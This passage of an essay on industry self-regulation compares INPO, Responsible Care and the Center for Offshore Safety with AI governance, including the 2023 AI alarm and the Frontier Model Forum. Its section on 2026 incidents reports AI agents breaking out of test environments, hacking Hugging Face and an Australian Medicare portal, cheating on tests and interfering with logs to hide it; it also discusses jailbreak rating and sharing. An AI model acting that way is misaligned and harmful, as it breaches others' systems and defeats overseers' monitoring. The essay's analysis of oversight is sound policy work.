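Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for a bias in this comparison. If companies joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, the program would look worse than it was. They therefore predicted each plant's membership partly from conditions at its owner's other plants. Dow Chemical, for example, might join because of pressure from regulators in New Jersey, but that pressure would not by itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Any later improvement in Louisiana could then count as an effect of the program.

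Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and the number of employees, by 7 to 9 percent, which is more than the average plant cut in a year. They assumed that companies do not pass cleaner technology from one plant to another, which is a strong assumption, although they ran statistical checks on it. Still, two studies with different methods found the same disappointing result, which is fairly good evidence that the early program did little to reduce pollution.

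### Outside audits

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded to such criticism by bringing in outsiders. In October 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported the industry's reply to Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security program. From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

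*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the certification audits had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit. Both studies measured only what certification added to the existing program.

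One likely reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for setting targets even if the targets are easy. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. It does not compare these facilities with those of non-members, a comparison the program had failed before.

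The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill viewed the program more favorably. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* cited an analysis that credited the program's success to peer pressure, with executives from leading companies pressing those from lagging ones at industry meetings. INPO also relies on peer pressure, but its inspectors grade the plants, so chief executives know which ones are behind. Before 2005, chemical executives had mainly one another's self-assessments to go on.

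King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation was also difficult because the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can sometimes improve through public relations without reducing emissions. People who share a fishery, by contrast, lose their catch if they overfish, whatever the public thinks of them. A utility can rely less on public relations after a meltdown.

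### Advice for the oil industry

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over the next eighty-six days. Two INPO officials took part in a meeting of the spill commission that year, according to Claims Journal. INPO's spokesman, Ron Smith, told the publication that INPO was willing to share its methods, but that other industries would have to see whether those methods worked for them. Michael Morris, the utility executive who had praised INPO's meetings of chief executives, was more confident. He said that with an INPO for oil, lessons about well pressure and drilling "would have been shared long before" the accident. But sharing lessons did not ensure that plants used them, since Peach Bottom had received INPO's event reports and left many of them unused.

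The commission concluded that the whole industry had a safety problem. Between 1996 and 2009, companies in the Gulf reported seventy-nine accidents in which they lost control of a well. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, objected that a single accident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, but the death rates are good evidence against this.

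The commission thought that an INPO for oil could work because the industry was rich and one company's blowout had hurt all the others. The government also had an unusual means of enforcement. The public owns the oil beneath federal waters, so the government could let companies drill there only if they joined a safety institute.

But the commission did not want to copy INPO exactly. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, told it that his industry kept moving to new places and using new technologies, whereas American reactors stay in one place and use a few familiar designs. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal offshore regulator, warned that inspections might reveal technical secrets to competitors. Oil executives also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The commission proposed audits by the proposed institute's staff and experts on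 loan from member companies, with protection for proprietary information. It suggested that each company report its scores to its board and insurers, and that the institute start with the riskiest wells because it could not inspect every operation at once.

The commission was firmest about keeping the institute separate from API, which wrote safety standards while lobbying against safety rules. In 1991 the offshore regulator proposed requiring every operator to adopt a safety management program. API persuaded it to wait for a voluntary standard, which API published in 1993. In the years before the blowout, API opposed another attempt to make such programs compulsory. The government required them in October 2010. One industry representative told the commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level nearly every company could already meet.

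### The Center for Offshore Safety

API created the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011 as one of its units. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) reports that API approves the center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews the work it produces for companies and the public. INPO also answers to its industry, because the companies it inspects control its board, but a separate trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, represents nuclear companies in Washington. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that INPO was not involved in policymaking.

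Few companies joined the center. The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* counted thirty members in May 2016, including ten service and equipment companies. By March 2021, Delimatsis and colleagues counted eighteen, including eleven operators and three drilling contractors. About sixty operators and seventeen drilling contractors worked in federal waters at the time. The National Academies thought the dues and the duty to share audit results might be keeping companies away.

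The center changed its membership terms in 2021, and World Oil (2022) reported that it covered about 75 percent of the offshore workforce's hours. It therefore seems to have reached most of the large companies. That is an achievement, but a small company can also cause a blowout, and INPO, by comparison, covers every commercial reactor in the country.

The center's role in inspections is less direct than INPO's. Since 2015, operators have had to choose an auditor accredited by the center, which had accredited five firms by 2021. The auditors check seventeen elements of a company's safety program, largely from a checklist, a method INPO avoids. An analysis of fifty-two programs in the third round of audits found that all the companies had a written program and that half of the deficiencies concerned putting it into practice. The audits had become more consistent, which the regulator credited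 to the center, but most deficiencies fell under the same five headings as in the previous round, including hazard analysis and equipment upkeep.

The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, can fine an operator or stop its work. In 2013 it cited twelve companies over the new rules and ordered five to halt operations because they had not submitted their audit plans and audits. Delimatsis and colleagues found that the bureau mostly used these powers against companies that missed deadlines. Its public records do not show how often it penalized a company for a weak program. The rules gave it no way to penalize the center.

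In 2016 the National Academies recommended an organization with no advocacy role. They suggested making the center independent of API and requiring every offshore company to join, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*. The center's director replied that it had already adopted several of the report's ideas and would "love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016). A later National Academies report listed the center's creation among the "strong, positive improvements" since the blowout.

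The center is also more open than INPO in that it published yearly summaries of its members' incidents and safety measures from 2014 to 2019, when the regulator was publishing little about the audits. Anyone judging the center should weigh this openness against its ties to API. Nobody seems to have compared its members' accidents with those of other operators, as King and Lenox did with pollution, so its effect on safety is unknown.

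### Why reactor start-ups hesitate

INPO's founders recruited utilities that already owned reactors and had just seen a reactor core melt at Three Mile Island, but many of today's new reactor companies have never built a reactor. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot program for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for suppliers. The department wanted the pilot reactors to sustain a chain reaction by July 4.

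Most of the start-ups that replied had not ruled out joining INPO, although the article described several as balking at it. Oklo hoped to join the supplier program that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join INPO's programs. Two companies replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply.

Aalo gave the most detailed reason. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said it was "too early" to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. He also questioned how a system built around large plants would apply to small ones. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, thought start-ups would question anything that did not contribute directly to their profits. They had not yet seen INPO make a plant more reliable, so they were more likely to regard it as red tape.

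Unlike utilities in 1979, start-ups also compete to sell rival designs to the same customers and investors. Place told Gallier it was understandable for them to protect their intellectual property. INPO was negotiating nondisclosure agreements so they could talk at all, and by April it had signed seven with companies outside the supplier program.

INPO's main argument to the new reactor companies is that they share the fate of the rest of the industry. Place also argued that better operation lowers costs and that much of INPO's experience applies to new designs, since people still make mistakes and the equipment that turns heat into electricity is often similar. INPO staff have helped a new type of gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay in China move from construction to operation. INPO has also set up a committee through which the new companies can suggest changes to how INPO works.

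Some start-ups will have practical reasons to cooperate later, including the need for insurance. Companies that license their plants under the NRC's traditional rules must also meet its training rule, and INPO is adjusting its accreditation process for them. But Place said in January that INPO had not decided what to do about reactors that the Department of Energy authorizes under the pilot program, though it expected to talk to their owners again when the reactors became commercial.

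TerraPower announced on July 21 that it had become the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as an operating member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). The company is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It already belonged to the supplier program and had a construction permit from the NRC, and it plans to apply for an operating license by March 2028. TerraPower is a useful precedent for start-ups that follow the same route, but it was not one of the nine pilot companies, and its decision is weak evidence of what a company with a very small reactor and no NRC license will do.

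### Fewer government inspections

The NRC is reducing its own inspections. On March 25, 2026, its commissioners approved a shorter program for operating reactors. Together with savings made in 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspections, this change would reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that security inspections would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The agency also decided to phase out the mock attacks it had run at every plant under a mandate from Congress after September 11, 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026).

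The NRC was responding to an act of Congress and to an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up nuclear construction. Its chair, Ho Nieh, said the changes "reflect the high levels of industry safety performance" (NRC, 2026). *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, named INPO among the contributors to that performance. But an NRC employee told CNN that federal inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems.

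The good record of existing plants cannot justify lighter oversight of start-ups, which have no record. At least one start-up was waiting to see what the NRC would require before deciding whether to join INPO. If the NRC requires little of small reactors because the industry polices itself well through INPO, it will remove one of the reasons for their owners to join.

### Conditions the other programs lacked

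Shared fate cannot explain why INPO became stronger than the other two programs, because chemical and offshore drilling companies shared a fate too. Bhopal damaged the reputation of every chemical company, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout threatened every company drilling in the Gulf. Both industries responded by organizing, and shared fate alone could not be expected to achieve much more.

Neither program could reliably identify the companies that were falling behind and penalize them. King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", and they thought the NRC had filled that role for INPO. The later history of Responsible Care suggests that the outsiders' knowledge matters a great deal. Its outside auditors issued certificates, but these did not lead to lower emissions. INPO's teams include people who run reactors, and a bad grade has consequences for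 the company.

Competition was probably a smaller obstacle than it seems, since INPO kept its members when many reactors moved into competitive electricity markets. But the owners of those reactors sold electricity, not reactor designs. Companies that compete through their technology, such as reactor start-ups and AI developers, have more to keep secret from visiting peers.

The number of companies may matter more. INPO oversaw only twenty-six utilities in 2010. The chemical industry had about 1,500 companies, and most of them never joined Responsible Care. Offshore drilling has a number in between, small enough that the government could have required every company to join a safety institute. The spill commission had pointed out that the government could do this through drilling leases, but ten years later membership in the center was still voluntary for any company outside API.

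## Alarm after an accident and alarm after a warning

The utilities founded INPO only after an accident, although critics had warned of one for years. An accident can settle arguments, show who was at fault and cost competitors money, and a warning seldom does any of this. But some warnings have led to action without an accident. In the 1970s biologists restricted their own genetic experiments before any had hurt anyone, and the United States restricted chemicals that destroy ozone before anyone had measured the damage. Experts' warnings about AI in 2023 led to company promises and government institutes within months, but to few binding rules. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems and did little harm, so these incidents fall between an accident and a warning.

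### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. The idea comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Kingdon's framework explains how governments make policy when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

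Kingdon described three streams of activity that mostly run separately: problems that people want the government to solve, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that politics includes elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. The streams occasionally meet in a "policy window", and a proposal can then become policy. Most windows close before anyone uses them, so it helps to have a workable proposal ready.

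Earlier warnings had supplied some of the ideas and people for the response to Three Mile Island, and the accident made others pay attention to them. The utilities announced their institute within three months, and they could draw on the Navy's method of inspection and a failure database they already had. The NRC turned to Carlyle Michelson, whose warning it had passed over before the accident.

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, public anger at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. Birkland found that Three Mile Island had less concrete results, in part because its effects were intangible. This fits Congress, which rejected every moratorium on new plants. But the utilities created INPO, the accident's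 most lasting product, without an act of Congress, so a study of legislation could easily overlook it.

Focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas, according to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a policy window opened than at predicting what will result.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

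Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the Reactor Safety Study, and the NRC published the final version in October 1975. Rasmussen's group listed the sequences of failures that could melt a core, estimated how often each part of a sequence would occur, and combined the estimates to get a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year that a core would melt. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with the danger from falling meteors.

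The industry cited the study as reassurance. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that it understated the risk. In September 1978 an NRC-appointed review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated how uncertain its figures were. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

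By then the critics had alarmed many people. In February 1976 three engineers at General Electric resigned and campaigned against nuclear power. That June, Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have severely restricted reactors unless their owners met strict conditions on safety, waste and liability. Utilities and reactor vendors helped pay for the campaign against it, and the measure lost by about two to one. But California's legislature passed a law barring new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Utilities treated the warnings mainly as an attack to rebut, and neither the vote nor the law led them to inspect one another's plants.

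One reason is that an accident is much stronger evidence about the risk than a clean record is. Suppose an executive gives equal weight to two experts, one who accepts the study's figure of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years and one who thinks the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Over 400 reactor-years, the optimist expects about a 2 percent chance of at least one meltdown, and the pessimist about 33 percent. If there is no meltdown, the executive should still give the pessimist a 41 percent chance of being right, down from 50 (0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.98)). If there is at least one, that chance rises to about 94 percent (0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.02)).

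The critics had also warned of mass casualties, but the accident did not settle whether they were right, because the containment held.

### What the accident added, and what it cost

The accident also gave the public specific organizations to blame and to target for reform. Before 1979, critics could say only that something would go wrong somewhere.

Other utilities also lost money. The NRC stopped licensing plants whose owners had nothing to do with Three Mile Island, and every chief executive could see what the accident was costing the plant's owner. The Kemeny Commission could compel testimony, so Babcock and Wilcox's managers had to explain what had happened to the 1977 memos. Congress can also summon witnesses about a future danger, but they can answer with predictions of their own.

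Relying on accidents to prompt reform means that somebody has to suffer one first. Three Mile Island was fortunate because it frightened the industry and hurt hardly anyone. The leak at Bhopal was far deadlier but led to Responsible Care, a weaker program than INPO, so the amount of harm is a poor guide to the strength of the institution that follows. Waiting for an accident is not a sensible way to learn if a technology's first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

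Reformers also tend to concentrate on the last failure. The NRC's reforms after 1979 mostly addressed what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island, and did not prevent the quite different problem of corrosion at Davis-Besse. INPO, whose evaluations were broader, missed the corrosion too.

Attention also fades. The next administration, for example, let Carter's oversight committee lapse. INPO lasted, partly because its members had agreed to pay annual dues and had tied their insurance to it.

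### Two warnings that led to rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied.

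About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions in proportion to the danger, such as sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the country's biological research, issued guidelines based on these ideas. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. The agency began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

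Asilomar is a counterexample to the rule that only accidents produce restraint, but it was an unusually easy case. The scientists who gave the warning ran the experiments themselves and had to give up only some months of work. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many followed them. Nobody can say how much harm the precautions prevented, because the danger turned out to be smaller than expected.

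The ozone case involved much larger commercial interests. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this, but the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected a loss of ozone.

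An international agreement took longer. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs over roughly a decade. They later strengthened it to a complete phaseout. Scientists had not yet firmly traced the Antarctic hole to CFCs when governments signed, but the discovery had made the danger much harder to dismiss. The American ban is thus a better example of a response to a warning than the treaty.

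In both cases someone could penalize those who refused to cooperate. The National Institutes of Health could withhold money, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. There were also affordable alternatives, since biologists could work in safer laboratories and a few chemical companies could develop substitutes. Responsible Care followed a terrible accident but had no comparable penalty. Based on these few cases, the ability to impose a penalty may matter more than whether the alarm came before or after the harm.

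### The AI alarm of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Utility executives in 1975 had denied that their plants were especially dangerous, whereas the AI executives said publicly that their products might be and kept building them.

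In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple the following July. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence.

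The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company might protect its model weights well but prefer not to explain how, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. But Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. INPO also keeps its findings about plants secret, but it sends evaluators to inspect them.

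President Biden went further in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary commitments stayed in place, which put little burden on the companies because there was no penalty for breaking them.

Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They agreed to keep meeting, and did. But the Paris summit in February 2025 gave more attention to AI's economic benefits, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

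Around the time of the Bletchley meeting, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and still tests them. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

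The alarm that followed the warnings of 2023 did contribute to some binding law. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and it added rules for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But the summit and the institutes depended on governments staying interested, and the American government's priorities changed within two years.

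### Intrusions by AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and visiting websites. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of their test environments during cybersecurity tests and hacked into other companies' systems. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported that twenty-nine members of Congress wrote to OpenAI in August and twenty-two to Anthropic. They asked, among other things, how OpenAI monitored its agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its controls.

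Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was one of the companies hit. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation nonprofit METR, described the intrusion to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, in part by interfering with logs.

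On June 19, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get private data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following months from emails that the government released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. It did not notify the Australian agency in charge of the portal until September 10, eighty-three days after the breach, when it wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Agency staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach only after nine days.

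OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and apologized for the breach and for its slow response. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On November 10 Albanese announced plans for a regulator that could penalize companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report incidents quickly. The government accepted all eighteen recommendations of a review it had ordered, including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. It has not published the full review.

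Albanese presented the regulator as a response to the breach, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). But the government had already been considering AI legislation, and the breach gave it a stronger argument, which is close to what Kingdon would predict. By September 25, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) had reported that laws expected from 2027 might require companies to disclose security breaches.

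The incidents of 2026 have some of the features that made Three Mile Island effective as an alarm. OpenAI's responsibility for the Medicare breach is clear, and Australia's new standards would apply to every frontier AI company that operates there, so OpenAI's rivals could also face consequences for its mistake. But the facts are harder to establish. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in its own records, and outsiders might otherwise never have heard of it. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey worried at the hearing that many incidents may never become public.

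The American inquiry has also been weaker than the one in 1979. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined the subcommittee's invitation to testify. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley of Missouri, asked whether developers should simply pay for the damage their systems cause, and Joni Ernst of Iowa argued that China would not pause if the United States did. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with the aim of regulating, which is broadly what the Kemeny Commission did.

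Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, called the incidents "our warning shots" at the same hearing. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term for an event in which AI visibly causes significant but not catastrophic damage. The Medicare breach may have been too minor to meet that definition. It looks more like the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which exposed a dangerous weakness but did almost no damage, except that this time the public heard about it.

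The same post suggests that people who want to influence AI policy should try to shape the media before a warning shot, perhaps with realistic fiction. *The China Syndrome* probably made people more frightened in 1979. But the utilities did not learn how to inspect a plant from that fear, and fear can just as easily lead to a rushed rule. The experience of 1979 better supports working out in advance what inspectors would check and who could penalize a company that failed.

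| Case | Trigger | Delay | Inquiry | Institution | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Partial meltdown, 1979 | 9 months to INPO | Presidential commission with subpoena power | INPO; a reformed NRC | INPO relies on peers and the insurer; the NRC can close plants |
| Reactor Safety Study | Disputed risk estimates, 1975 | No industry body before the accident | Expert review for the NRC | None for inspecting plants | None on plant operation; California restricted new plants |
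| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' letter, 1974 | 2 years to federal guidelines | Asilomar conference | Federal guidelines for laboratories | Loss of research grants |
| Ozone | Prediction in 1974; measured loss in 1985 | 4 years to the US ban; 13 to the treaty | Scientific assessments | Montreal Protocol | National law and trade restrictions |
| AI alarm of 2023 | Open letters | 4 months to the first commitments; 8 to the institutes | Summits, with no power to compel | Safety institutes | Mostly voluntary; some law in Europe and California |
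| Medicare breach | Intrusion by an AI agent, 2026 | 5 months to the planned regulator | Government review, not published in full | Australian regulator, planned | Financial penalties, if parliament agrees |

After warnings about AI, governments set up the first safety institutes about as quickly as the utilities set up INPO after the accident at Three Mile Island. But INPO had dues, inspectors and soon the backing of an insurer. Australia's planned regulator would be backed by legal penalties, which the institutes lack. The country's parliament has yet to pass the law, and the breach did so little damage that the public may lose interest before then.

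## Industry bodies of the frontier AI companies

Leading AI developers founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. It publishes guidance and helps members share information about threats, but it does not inspect or grade its members. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set rules for testing models, reporting incidents and qualifying auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators are the closest thing the industry has to INPO's inspectors, although each company agreed its own terms with them.

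### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A company can therefore be several months behind the leaders and still qualify.

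In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still had only those six members. They did not include xAI (which develops Grok), the French company Mistral, or any Chinese developer. INPO, by contrast, had signed up most of the eligible utilities within a year of Three Mile Island.

Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees and control its board. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), each company has one seat, and at least four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. The chief executives on INPO's board can order changes at their own plants, but a policy director who learns of a safety problem has to persuade someone else at the company to fix it. The Forum is legally a trade association but does not lobby, unlike the American Petroleum Institute, the parent of the Center for Offshore Safety.

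The Forum's revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. INPO's first planned budget was nearly four times as large, even before adjusting for inflation. The evaluation nonprofit METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The Forum can write reports and run working groups on this budget, but it could not inspect six large companies.

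The members also support outside research. The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million program, in late 2023. It awarded $4 million to twelve recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to eleven in November 2025. The Forum took over the fund after the institute running it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Another paid for about 1,000 prompts that test whether models would help with bacterial weapons.

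### Guidance without inspections

Most of the Forum's publications explain how to test models and manage their risks. Several concern frontier AI frameworks, in which a company sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Others cover computer security, assessments by outsiders, and when a model's knowledge of biology calls for stronger safeguards. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a company should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts, and those it should keep to itself. Unlike INPO, the Forum does not send anyone to check whether its members follow its guidance.

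The Frontier Model Forum has recently produced a rating scale, but it grades jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the rating combines four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

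Suppose one jailbreak is a paragraph that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get working code for attacking many kinds of computer systems. Another takes an expert several days and yields only what is already in textbooks. The pasted paragraph would be rated much more serious, and a company with limited staff should fix that jailbreak first. INPO grades its event reports for a similar reason.

The Forum does not yet know whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and plans to test this. It is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. Each year, INPO shows the chief executives of its member companies how their plants compare. The Forum's ratings, even if they prove consistent, will not show which AI companies have the weakest safeguards unless someone tests every company's models in the same way and compares the results.

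### Sharing information among competitors

The Frontier Model Forum's closest equivalent to INPO's event reports is its information-sharing agreement, which all its members signed in March 2025 after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. The agreement covers flaws that let people defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. Members share this information only with one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

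AI companies have more reason than the utilities of 1979 to worry about what a rival might do with their information. The agreement therefore lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all connected with safety or security. For example, a company that learns of a jailbreak from a competitor may use it to strengthen its safeguards but not to make its products more capable. The arrangement is also meant to protect trade secrets and keep the companies from breaking antitrust law.

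The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, better safety procedures and information about security flaws. They have also used the shared material to write guidance on biology and computer security requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

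The update does not give the number of reports, the share from each company, or an example of a resulting fix. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had written that it was unclear in detail how the agreement worked and how much companies used it. The number of reports and each company's share matter because companies can join such a system and barely use it, as the utilities did with their failure database in the 1970s. The Forum could publish a count of reports from each member without revealing anything dangerous.

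The agreement is also voluntary, and the Forum's slides for a government workshop in May 2026 describe it as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" (Frontier Model Forum). In a brief from the same week, the Forum favors laws that require reports only of clearly defined, serious incidents. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, partly because companies might share less if sharing created a legal duty to report.

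That concern is reasonable, and INPO made a similar argument in court. But INPO's members have to report to it. Under the Forum's agreement, a company whose agent escapes from a test can decide whether to tell the others, as the owner of Davis-Besse could in 1977.

The brief also warns that information can go unused when nobody is responsible for receiving and acting on it. This happened to Bert Dunn's memos at Babcock and Wilcox. The Forum has no way to check whether its members have given anyone that responsibility.

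### From a federal proposal to a private one

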